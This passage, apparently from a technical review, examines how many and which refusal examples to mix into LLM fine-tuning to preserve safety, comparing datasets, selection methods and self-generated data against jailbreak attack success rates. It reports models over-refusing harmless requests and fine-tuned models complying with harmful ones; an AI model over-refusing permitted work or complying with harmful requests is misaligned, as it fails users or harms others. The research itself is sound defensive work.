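| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The first 50 safety examples did little. Most of the improvement came between 50 and 250, and doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 lowered the harm score by only 0.07. Even 1,000 examples lengthened training by just 5%, so the number of weight updates can't explain this pattern. Choosing the examples carefully instead of at random improved some of these figures, mainly when there were fewer of them.

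This curve probably measures instilling safety, although Pham and colleagues' title and description of their work refer to preventing its loss. They call the model "Llama 2 7B", which is Meta's name for the base model. The safety-trained version has "Chat" in its name. Their Llama 3 results also suggest that they used the base model. With 50 and 100 random examples, the base version of Llama 3 had harm scores of 2.09 and 1.80, almost the same as Llama 2. Llama 3 Instruct, which had been through Meta's safety training, scored 1.28 and 0.83.

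The Llama 2 curve falls to 0.83 at about 300 examples. By this comparison, a model already trained to refuse needed about a third as many. The comparison is rough because Instruct models differ from base models in more than safety, and because the paper gives no score for Llama 3 Instruct without safety examples. The model family also matters. A Mistral model scored 0.72 with 100 examples, lower than either version of Llama 3.

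People tend to miss this distinction when they cite these results. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) credits Bianchi and colleagues with showing that up to 5% safety data is enough to maintain safety during fine-tuning, but their models had no earlier safety training to maintain. A company that starts from an aligned checkpoint and has harmless data may well need less than 5%, but it could need more if its learning rate is high.

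### When more safety data made models less safe

Fang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on preserving safety. They varied the mixing ratio from 0% to 30% for two models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Each model generated its own safety examples. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers that the WildGuard classifier flagged as unsafe.

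A ratio of 10% safety examples worked best. For Llama, a ratio near 30% was clearly worse, but still much better than no safety data. On WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised harmful requests, Llama's harmful score rose from 10.5% to 22.9% after training on GSM8K mathematics problems alone. When safety examples were mixed in, the score was 0.9% at a ratio of 10% and 8.1% near 30%. With the harder MATH problems, it was 0.6% at 10% and 4.5% near 30%. OLMo was much safer to begin with, and a 10% ratio reduced its score after GSM8K training from 2.9% to 1.7%.

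Fang and colleagues suggest that a large volume of additional data introduces noise and makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse. Their design allows other explanations, because they held the total at 7,168 examples for both mathematics tasks. Going from 10% to 30% safety examples raised their number from about 717 to 2,150 and cut the mathematics problems from about 6,451 to 5,018. The reduction in mathematics problems is an unlikely cause, since training on fewer of them should do less damage to refusals.

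The mix of safety examples may have changed as the ratio rose. The researchers wanted half of them to be requests that the model had originally answered harmfully, with the harmful answer replaced by a refusal. Such requests typically made up less than 10% of the pool. A 10% ratio uses about 360 of them, and a 30% ratio would need about 1,075. If there weren't enough, the rest of the larger set was filled with examples that taught the model little. That could matter a great deal for Llama, because the corrected examples accounted for most of the drop in its harmful score. At a 10% ratio, that score, averaged over all tasks and tests, was 6.3% with no safety data, 5.0% with safety data that left out the corrected examples, and 0.6% with them included.

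*DataRx* (Zhang and colleagues) also used GSM8K and varied the share of safety examples, which were sampled at random from two public datasets. With BeaverTails, ASR rose as the share of safety data grew. With Aegis, a small amount reduced ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The difference between the datasets appeared even at a 1% ratio. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average ASR was 67.7% with BeaverTails and 5.4% with Aegis, compared with 31.0% without safety data.

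Some answers in the supposedly safe portion of BeaverTails help with the harmful request, so adding more of the data trains the model further to comply. To explain the Aegis result, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sampled examples covered too few kinds of harm and that the model overfitted to them, but they did not test this.

Adding more safety data also helps little if the data covers the wrong behavior. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes four models that became less trustworthy with private information after fine-tuning on examples that were appropriate in a research setting. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the task examples four to one (λ = 4), a far higher ratio than in the other experiments. In terms of Chen's bound, the problem is the mismatch between the safety data and the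 behavior at stake, which a larger λ does not reduce.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Too much safety data, even if it is clean and relevant, can make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B refused more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions when its training data included 2,000 safety examples. They suspected the cause was too few training examples of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples, but beyond about 500 examples, their Llama 2 model gained very little additional safety.

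Those 2,000 examples made up 9% of the training set, close to the 10% that Fang and colleagues recommend. The models were very different, so mixing in 10% may not cause the same over-refusal in theirs. But Fang and colleagues measured only harmfulness and task accuracy, so their results don't show how many harmless requests the models refused at 10%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used a similar share in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, and their model refused many more harmless requests. They trained Mistral-7B on three tasks in succession, each with 5,000 task examples and the same 500 safety examples, of which 350 were refusals and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that looked suspicious. The final model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 51.1 points lower than the original model's, but its refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests from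 OR-Bench rose by 53.4 points.

Safety examples made up only 9% of the training data, but that figure understates how strongly the training pushed the model toward refusal. The researchers averaged the task loss and the safety loss separately within each batch, then added them with equal weight. In any batch that contained a safety example, λ was therefore 1, ten times the ratio of safety examples to task examples in the data. When they trained the model to match the original model's outputs on the same 500 examples, instead of the supplied answers, over-refusal rose by only 5.1 points and ASR fell by 5.4.

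Adding harmless look-alikes can recover some of the lost helpfulness without removing any safety examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful requests refused 32% to 36% of ordinary harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks lowered this to between 14% and 17%. However, ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the model was trained on the hardest harmful requests, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when it was trained on randomly chosen ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also settled on equal numbers, with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 look-alikes, after trying 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 look-alikes.

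Adding general instructions seems to be a less dependable way to reduce over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes six training runs of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, all with the same 1,539 refusals, in which the share of general instructions rose from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal on 184 harmless requests was 9.2% when the share was 10%, 5.4% at 30%, 21.2% at 50% and 9.2% again at 60%. Some of this variation may be chance because each setting was run only once, but the results show no steady improvement.

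### Is it the count or the share that matters?

The sweeps described so far don't show whether protection depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the training data. Bianchi and Pham kept the task data at 20,000 examples and Fang kept the total fixed, so in all three the number and the share rose together. If 500 safety examples protect a model whatever the size of the task data, a company with 1,000 task examples and one with 100,000 both need 500. If protection instead depends on a share of 2.4%, the first needs about 25 and the second about 2,500. Pham and colleagues warn that the effect may differ with a much smaller or larger task set.

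*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the number of safety examples from their share of the training data. It used full fine-tuning to strengthen models that already had safety training, keeping 4,000 safety examples and varying the number of general instructions from 4,000 to 20,000. The more general data was added, the less safety improved. In a related comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate on WildJailbreak of 18.3% before training, 0.05% after training on the 4,000 safety examples alone, and 15.3% when 12,000 general instructions were mixed in. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 40.1%, 0.05% and 16.3%.

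With the number of safety examples fixed, their share of the training data made a large difference. But the models with near-perfect scores were damaged. Llama's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 9.3% after training on safety data alone, and Mou and colleagues noticed that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. On two other jailbreak tests, training on the mixed data still kept ASR at about 2% to 3% for both models. Adding general data can also increase the number of weight updates, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the share.

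The share of safety data depends on whether repeated examples are counted. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K six times and on 2,483 safety examples once, and the attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests fell to nearly 0%. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so safety examples made up a quarter of the distinct examples but only about 5% of the training data once repeats are included.

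Answer length may matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues mixed in 1% Aegis examples for every task, with similar counts, but the benefit varied widely. For Mistral-7B, ASR fell from 77.1% to 15.7% when the task was WinoGrande, where the model picks one of two options, but only from 67.5% to 66.7% when the task was translating paragraphs. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, falling from 16.5% to 1.8% for WinoGrande and from 14.0% to 12.0% for translation. Averaging the loss over tokens would produce this kind of result, because a refusal has many times more tokens than a one-letter answer but far fewer than a translated paragraph. However, the tasks differ in other ways, and this explanation does not fit Qwen's strong response to Aegis in code training, where answers are also long.

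A proper test of whether the share or the number of safety examples matters would start from an aligned checkpoint and combine safety sets of 50, 200 and 800 examples with task sets of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. Safety examples make up 2.4% of the data in three of the nine combinations, so those three models should be equally safe if the share decides the outcome. If the number decides it, models trained with the same number of safety examples should be equally safe, however much task data they had. All nine combinations would need the same number of weight updates and several random seeds, and the test would need to measure over-refusal as well as ASR.

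A cheaper experiment would keep the task data fixed and compare 1,000 different refusals, each seen once, with 100 refusals, each seen ten times. The safety loss would have about the same weight in both runs, so any difference in safety would come from the variety of the examples. If nearly all refusals change the model's weights in the same way, as the gradients of single examples suggest, the 100 repeated refusals should do almost as well on direct requests.

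## Which safety examples protect best

Most of the figures so far come from safety examples that researchers drew at random from a larger collection. Some examples help far more than others, so a company adding only 100 has good reason to choose them carefully. Researchers have compared examples by the type of answer they contain, the range of harms they cover, and whether the model already refuses the request.

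### Refusals of harmful requests

Bianchi and colleagues published 2,483 safety examples, not all of which are refusals. Pham and colleagues sorted the examples into four types with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a request is harmful and whether the answer refuses it.

| Request | Answer | Example from the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | A request for steps to steal from Starbucks, with an apology and a refusal |
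| Harmful | Safe reply | A request to research religions with customs that others find intolerable, with a general discussion and a call for respect |
| Harmless | Refusal | A request to research robbery laws in Kentucky, with a warning that robbery is illegal |
| Harmless | Helpful reply | A request to demonstrate how to cook something, with an offer to help |

In one experiment, researchers added 50 random safety examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture, with ten random trials. Examples of refusing harmful requests consistently gave the lowest harm scores, while the model's helpfulness on ordinary instructions stayed about the same for every type.

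Pham and colleagues suggest that refusals provide a clearer signal, but they did not test why. One likely reason is that a refusal directly trains the opening words that harm tests largely depend on, whereas a careful discussion of religious customs begins much like any other helpful answer.

Refusals also did better in a second collection, BeaverTails, which includes many harmful requests with unsafe answers. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini replace about 3,000 of these answers with refusals, which cost roughly $0.70 and took about five hours for each version of the set. At every sample size, random samples of the rewritten examples gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than random samples of the pairs labeled safe in BeaverTails. The two sets differ in their requests as well as their answers, so the refusals may not account for the whole gain. Still, the price suggests that a company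 with a list of harmful requests can produce suitable answers cheaply.

### Covering the kinds of harm

A small random sample can miss whole kinds of harm. To prevent this, Pham and colleagues had a language model assign each safety example to one or more harm categories. In stratified sampling, they then drew equal numbers at random from every category. In prototype sampling, they instead took the most typical examples of each category. This method represents the text of an example d as a list of numbers E(d), called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. If D_c is the set of examples in category c, the centre of the category is the average

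v_c = (1/|D_c|) Σ E(d), summed over all d in D_c.

Prototype sampling ranks the examples by the cosine similarity between E(d) and v_c, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and keeps the top few from each category. Pham and colleagues also tried a similarity method that needs no category labels in the collection and compares each candidate with BeaverTails examples that belong to a single category. They ran all three methods on the full collection, then on only the refusals of harmful requests.

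The table gives the resulting harm scores for Llama 2 7B, on the same scale from 0 to 4 as before. Without safety examples, the model scored 2.37. The ± figures are confidence intervals over repeated random draws. Prototype and similarity sampling always pick the same examples, so they have no interval.

| Selection method | 100 examples | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
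| Stratified | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.53 ± 0.02 |
| Stratified, refusals only | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| Prototype, refusals only | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Similarity, refusals only | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Stratified refusals beat random examples by 0.29 points at 150 examples, 0.15 at 250 and only 0.04 at 1,000, where the intervals overlap. They also lowered the ASR on SALAD-Bench attacks from 27.4% to 20.4% at 150 examples, but only from 7.1% to 6.3% at 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 contains 40% of the collection, so it probably covers most kinds of harm and includes plenty of refusals.

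About 205 random examples would be needed to match 150 stratified refusals, and about 325 to match 250, based on interpolation between the random scores in the table. Careful selection therefore reduced the number of examples needed by roughly a quarter.

It is harder to tell how much of this saving came from balancing the categories. With 100 examples, stratified sampling from the full collection did no better than random sampling, and the gain appeared only when the set was restricted to refusals. With 150, balancing the categories also helped. A random sample of refusals would separate the two effects, but Pham and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

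They claim in their abstract that adding 0.05% more training data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%, and they repeat the claim in the peer-reviewed version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025). The 0.05% should be 0.5%. A 41% reduction matches the fall from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. Adding 0.05% would mean ten examples, and the smallest set they tested had 50. The 1.39 also looks lucky, because the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples. With 100 examples, stratified refusals reduced harmfulness by 33% on average, compared with 22% for random examples.

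Stratified refusals also protected better than random examples in models that already had safety training. With 100 examples, the harm score of Llama 3 Instruct was 0.70 ± 0.04 with stratified refusals and 0.83 ± 0.05 with random examples. For Qwen2.5 Instruct, the scores were 0.97 ± 0.05 and 1.09 ± 0.07.

Broad coverage may matter more for jailbreaks than for direct requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* measured coverage with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many thousands of features. Some features correspond to recognizable topics, such as biological weapons. The researchers counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in safety data than in Alpaca. They then built a set one request at a time, always adding the request with the most new safety features per word.

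They used this method to pick 1,200 examples from a pool of 26,000, then used those examples to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 10.0% of SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, compared with 19.7% after training on 1,200 random examples. On SALAD-Bench's direct requests, the rate was already low with random examples, at 3.5%, and fell only to 2.2% with the selected ones. Choosing representatives from groups of requests with similar general meanings did little better than random selection on the jailbreaks, at 17.8%. These results fit the earlier evidence that training on refusals of different direct requests changes the weights in similar directions. If so, variety adds little protection against direct requests, and a test that uses only direct requests will understate the value of variety.

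### Examples that the model still gets wrong

Even a good refusal teaches the model very little if the model already refuses that request, because the example's gradient is small. *DataRx* (Zhang et al.) tested this with harmful requests from the Aegis dataset, separating the easy ones, which the model refused, from the hard ones, which it answered unsafely. Every request was given the same one-sentence refusal as its target answer, so that the two groups differed only in their requests. Training on the hard examples produced a lower ASR than training on the easy ones for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

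The DataRx method replaces the division into easy and hard with a continuous score. It starts from 200 anchor examples, made up of 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, spread evenly over 20 categories of harm. The researchers run each request and answer through the model and record the internal state at the final token in every layer. For layer l, let r_l be the average state for the refusals and c_l the average for the compliant answers. If h_l(x, y) is the state for a request x with an answer y, the layer's refusal score is

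s_l(x, y) = cos(h_l(x, y), r_l) − cos(h_l(x, y), c_l).

It is positive when the state is closer to the refusals than to the compliant answers. The overall refusal score R(x, y) is the average of s_l over all layers, which avoids having to decide which layer matters most. DataRx then compares the answer in the safety dataset with the answer that the model itself gives before fine-tuning:

safety adaptation score = R(x, dataset answer) − R(x, model's own answer).

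A high score means that the dataset answer is much more of a refusal than the answer the model would have written. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests and selects those with the highest scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two layers and receives a request about breaking into a neighbour's house. The dataset's refusal has a similarity of 0.70 to the refusal average and 0.60 to the compliance average in the first layer, and 0.80 and 0.60 in the second. The layer scores are 0.10 and 0.20, so R is 0.15. The model's own answer warns against burglary but then offers tips. Its similarities are 0.62 and 0.66 in the first layer and 0.60 and 0.72 in the second, so its layer scores are −0.04 and −0.12 and its R is −0.08. The safety adaptation score is 0.15 − (−0.08) = 0.23. If the model had refused by itself, with an R of 0.16, the score would have been −0.01 and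 the example would have ranked far lower.

In the published examples, a request about defacing Mount Rushmore scored 0.24, the gap between 0.14 for the dataset's refusal and −0.10 for the model's own answer. A request about robbing the Louvre scored −0.02 because the model already refused it. A request about slipping an insect into someone's food scored −0.27 because the model refused, while the supposedly safe answer in the dataset complied. The score therefore picks out bad answers in the dataset as well as weaknesses in the model.

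Ranking examples by the gap between the two answers' refusal scores worked better than ranking them by the dataset answer's score alone. With the top 100 Aegis examples, Llama's average ASR was 0.67% when Zhang and colleagues ranked by the gap and 3.36% when they ranked by the dataset answer's score. Ranking by the gap also worked better for the other two models and for BeaverTails.

In the main experiment, they added 1% safety data to each of their seven tasks. The table gives the ASR averaged across the tasks and the same three tests as before. "Stratified refusals" is Pham and colleagues' method, which Zhang and colleagues reran for comparison.

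| Safety examples added (1%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, stratified refusals | 27.89% | 22.65% | 71.72% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, stratified refusals | 6.04% | 5.65% | 32.90% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

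In the headline result, Llama's ASR drops from 59.23% with random BeaverTails examples to 13.70% with DataRx. (Another table in the paper gives 17.19% for DataRx, but the results for the seven tasks do average 13.70%.) Much of that drop comes from avoiding damage the random examples caused. Llama's ASR was 20.24% with no safety examples, and DataRx improved on that by about 6.5 points. Selecting stratified refusals had already removed most of the damage, but it still left Llama and Qwen slightly less safe than they were without safety data.

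The choice of dataset mattered more than how examples were selected from it. Random examples from Aegis protected Llama and Mistral better than the best selection from BeaverTails did. Within Aegis, DataRx beat stratified refusals by only one to three points, and the figures have no error ranges.

In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of dataset mattered even more when first training a model to be safe. They safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that were mostly mathematics problems but 10% harmful. After safety training on 5,000 random safety examples from BeaverTails, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of 1,000 BeaverTails requests. With 2,500 examples from a collection of refusals instead, the rate was 26.5%. Their own method of selecting safety examples lowered these rates by about four and five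 points, to 61.3% and 21.4%.

Choosing safety examples by answer length can be much worse than choosing them at random. When Zhang and colleagues used the examples with the longest answers in Aegis, Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) was 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for random examples. The longest answers in a safety dataset are probably the least likely to be plain refusals.

Training on hard examples also makes models refuse more harmless requests. In the runs of *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* that included harmless look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the jailbreak requests gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a lower ASR than training on a random half. But the model then refused 49% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 30% after training on the random half and 22% before any extra training. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off, refusing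 66% after the hardest half and 52% after the random half. The researchers suggest that easier harmful requests help a model learn finer distinctions. A company whose users often write role-play prompts might reasonably prefer the random half.

Safety examples protect best when they target the refusals that the new task will damage, which are not quite the same as the model's weaknesses before fine-tuning. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing safety examples while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on instructions mixed with potentially unsafe conversations. Their safety score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the protected model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned without protection. Random examples scored 80.8%, and examples with a high loss, which are hard for the model, scored 82.9%. Examples whose gradients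 conflicted most strongly with the task's gradients scored 84.5%. Combining loss and gradient conflict, and choosing again at each epoch as the model changed, scored highest at 88.0%.

### The data behind a small set

Counts of selected examples leave out the data and computing used to select them. Pham and colleagues needed a labelled collection of 2,483 examples to find their best 150. A company that had to write its own examples could match those 150 with about 205 random ones, which would be far cheaper than writing 2,483 and discarding all but 150. It could also get much of the benefit of selection without a larger pool by writing only refusals and spreading them over the categories of harm from the start. Selection makes more sense when a suitable public dataset already exists, or when the company wants to use few safety examples to limit over-refusal.

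DataRx added about 72 safety examples to the GSM8K mathematics problems, but it also uses 200 anchor examples. Half of the anchors are compliant answers to harmful requests, which a company may not want to collect or store. The method also has to generate the model's own answer to every candidate request, then run the model on both answers to get the scores. All of this depends on the model, so a company that switches models has to repeat the work.

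Finding hard examples by repeated sampling takes far more computing. *Self-Mined Hardness* sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 requests, 320,000 in all, and had three classifiers judge every one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,388 requests had both safe and unsafe answers and were suitable for training. The hardest half contained 1,194 requests.

Selecting examples can take longer than training on the full set. Liu and colleagues spent 3.87 hours choosing 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples and 1.29 hours training on them. Training on all 11,604 took 3.01 hours. The harmful scores were nearly the same, at 61.3% for the selected examples and 62.5% for the full set. They regard selection as something done once, because others can reuse the chosen examples. At these speeds, it would save time overall from the third training run onwards. However, they repeated the selection for each other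 model they tested, so those tests do not show how well a set chosen for one model works on another.

Coverage-based selection looks more promising in this respect. The set chosen with a Llama model's sparse autoencoder, combined with harmless look-alikes, also gave the best balance of safety and over-refusal when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on it. Processing takes 10.7 milliseconds per example, so a single GPU can process a pool of 26,000 examples in less than five minutes. But the method requires a ready-made autoencoder as well as the pool.

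The number of examples selected for training can be much smaller than the number available. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which studies models that reason before answering, 700 examples selected from a pool of 40,000 gave safety comparable to training on the full set. Using fewer examples shortens training, but the size of the pool is closer to the amount of safety data that someone had to collect.

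## Matching safety examples to the model and the task

The same number of safety examples can protect a model or harm it, as the contrast between Aegis and BeaverTails showed. The outcome depends partly on the dataset's mix of refusals and other answers, who wrote the answers, and whether the requests are worded like those the model will receive in use.

### Examples written by the model itself

The most suitable safety examples for a model may be the ones its developers used, but developers rarely publish these, even when they release the weights. Fang and colleagues therefore had each model generate similar examples, using a method called GR-SAP. For each of 38 kinds of harm, such as theft and hate speech, they gave the model an unfinished conversation. In it, the user says that the assistant has just refused a specific request and asks it to repeat that request, and the assistant has begun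 to do so. The model completed the assistant's reply by writing a harmful request. With 512 attempts for each kind of harm, each model wrote up to 19,456 requests, which it then answered in new conversations.

The researchers then filtered the requests. They used a small language model to measure how predictable each one was and dropped the most and least predictable 5%. They also removed near-duplicates and requests that had little to do with the intended kind of harm. WildGuard then flagged unsafe answers, such as one in which Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel. The researchers gave the model each flagged request again with an instruction to refuse it, and replaced the old answer with the new one. They aimed for these corrected cases to make up half of the training sample. The whole process took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU.

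Fang and colleagues compared this data with Aegis and BeaverTails on five tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions. They replaced 10% of the task data, or 717 to 1,024 examples, with safety examples. The table gives harmful scores, here the percentage of answers that WildGuard judged unsafe, averaged over the five tasks, four sets of harmful requests and three runs.

| Safety examples (10%) | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
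|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Self-generated | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | not public | not public | not public |

The effect of a public dataset depended heavily on how safe the model already was. Aegis made Mistral much safer, but it made OLMo, which already gave almost no harmful answers, slightly less safe than it would have been with no safety data. BeaverTails made the three safer models much less safe but hardly changed Mistral, which gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests even when fine-tuned without BeaverTails.

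Self-generated data was the only kind that helped all four models. It clearly beat Aegis on OLMo and Llama. For Qwen and Mistral, the gaps are about one point in opposite directions, and the Aegis results varied by about three points between runs, so these are ties. Self-generated data may also have lowered Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, which averaged 73.1%, compared with 80.8% with Aegis and 82.4% with no safety data, though it varied widely between runs.

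OLMo is the only one of the four models with public alignment data, and for it, self-generated examples worked as well as the original ones. This is a fairly weak test, because fine-tuning without any safety data had raised OLMo's harmful score by only 0.35 points.

### Why answers labelled safe can teach compliance

The most likely cause of the damage from BeaverTails is the way its answers were produced. Pairs labeled "unsafe" were not the cause, because Fang and colleagues had removed them. Unfamiliar requests can't explain the damage either, since BeaverTails also supplied one of the four test sets.

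To build the *BeaverTails* dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took provocative questions from earlier collections and generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that they found poorly aligned for safety. They set the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes the model's wording more random. More than 70 paid annotators then judged whether each question and answer, taken together, posed a risk in any of 14 categories. The answers in the first release averaged 61 words.

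A "safe" label in this scheme means the exchange is free of risk. Refusals meet that standard, but so do vague answers and answers that steer the user toward something harmless. Ji and colleagues intended this because they thought a good assistant should guide people instead of turning them away. This is a problem for anyone using the pairs to preserve refusals, because a harmless but cooperative answer still trains the model to begin by complying.

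Some labels are also doubtful. When several annotators judged the same pair, they agreed on its safety 81.7% of the time. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a system for judging content against written safety policies and examines BeaverTails pairs on which the system and the original label disagreed. Most disagreements arose because the two schemes define harm differently, but a smaller share involved answers that gave a disclaimer and then the instructions anyway. Fang and colleagues blame noisy, unverified data for the damage, but they did not measure how much of it came from wrong labels and how much from harmless cooperation.

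Replacing the answers solves either problem, as Pham and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. *Representation Noising* (2024) presents a defence against harmful fine-tuning that needs a refusal for every harmful question. It used Llama-2-7b-chat to write new answers to BeaverTails questions and a classifier to check them, which gave 18,106 pairs.

Even a collection that consists mostly of refusals can make a model less safe if a company picks the wrong examples from it. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and mixed in the 100 longest examples from Bianchi's collection at a 50% ratio. The attack success rate (ASR) on Harmful Instructions was 39.4%, compared with 0% when they used the ordinary collection or no safety data.

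### Whether the author of the answer matters

Most of GR-SAP's improvement came from correcting the answers in its safety data, which suggests that using the model's own words was not the main reason the method worked. With Llama 3's unedited requests and answers, the average harmful score was 5.91%, barely better than with no safety data. Filtering them made no clear difference, leaving the score at 5.99%.

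There is a mathematical reason to expect little from unedited answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. If the model samples answers from this distribution, the average gradient of their log-probability is

Σ P(y | x) ∇ log P(y | x) = ∇ Σ P(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. At the start of fine-tuning, then, a model's own answers do not push it in any direction on average. They begin to pull it back only when the task data has moved it, and at best they return it to where it started. That was good enough for OLMo, whose score with unedited data was 0.55%. Llama 3 started out less safe, and its unedited answers included harmful ones. A corrected answer is one that the model was unlikely to give, so it pushes toward refusal from the first step and can leave the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

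Fang and colleagues offer a different justification, which is that self-generated data resembles the original alignment data. In the notation of Chen's bound, where D and μ describe the original requests and answers, they show that the total mismatch is

KL(D ‖ D̂) + E[KL(μ ‖ P)],

the mismatch in requests plus the mismatch in answers. They argue that both terms are small. As evidence, they compared OLMo's unedited data with its original alignment data using MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Requests scored 0.455 and answers 0.646, while three public datasets averaged 0.293 and 0.244. The self-generated data is clearly closer, but a score of 0.455 hardly shows that the mismatch in requests is negligible. The argument also covers only unedited answers, which did little for Llama.

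The results also call for caution because WildGuard both selected the answers to correct and graded the final models, so training targeted the behaviour that the grader penalizes. For the original Mistral model, WildGuard classified 37.3% of answers as harmful and Llama Guard 3 only 23.6%, so the choice of grader can change the size of a result considerably.

Isolating the effect of authorship would require training two models on the same requests, one with refusals it wrote itself and the other with refusals written by another model. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Safety for Whom?*, but for answers to harmless requests. They trained Qwen3-8B on 32,405 refusals of manipulative political requests and added 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal. The model refused 15.2% of the 250 harmless XSTest questions when the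 helpful answers came from an outside dataset and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them itself, compared with 2.0% before training. The rate of unsafe answers on three other tests rose modestly.

The new answers had also passed a check for helpfulness, which the outside ones had not, so the researchers do not claim that authorship caused the improvement. Still, a company adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to its safety data can have its own model answer them at little cost.

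Self-written refusals are harder to obtain. Even when explicitly told to refuse, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 political requests, about 20% of the pool. López-Ávila and colleagues cut the failures to 79 by retrying with up to four levels of increasingly firm instructions. The failed requests may well be the hardest ones, from which the model can learn the most, so they are worth keeping even though dropping them would have been simpler.

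### Questions and instructions

The wording of the request can matter even when the answer stays the same. Bianchi and colleagues created their safety instructions by rewriting harmful questions, turning "How do I break into a house?" into an instruction to write a step-by-step guide. To compare the two forms, they trained LLaMA 7B on ordinary instructions plus safety examples that were all questions, all instructions, or half of each.

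All three versions gave low harmfulness scores, but the models trained only on safety questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the others. The half-and-half mixture did better than questions alone, so a company that expects both kinds of request loses little by including both. LLaMA 7B had no earlier safety training, and the choice between questions and instructions might matter less for an aligned checkpoint already trained on many forms of refusal.

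A related test suggests that a model's stated opinions don't reliably predict what it will do. Bianchi and colleagues asked models about hateful claims, using questions that began "Do you think that". Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with the claims, but it still wrote in support of such claims when instructed to. The test requests used only a few fixed phrasings, so the finding may not hold for all phrasings.

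### Harmful requests that look like the task

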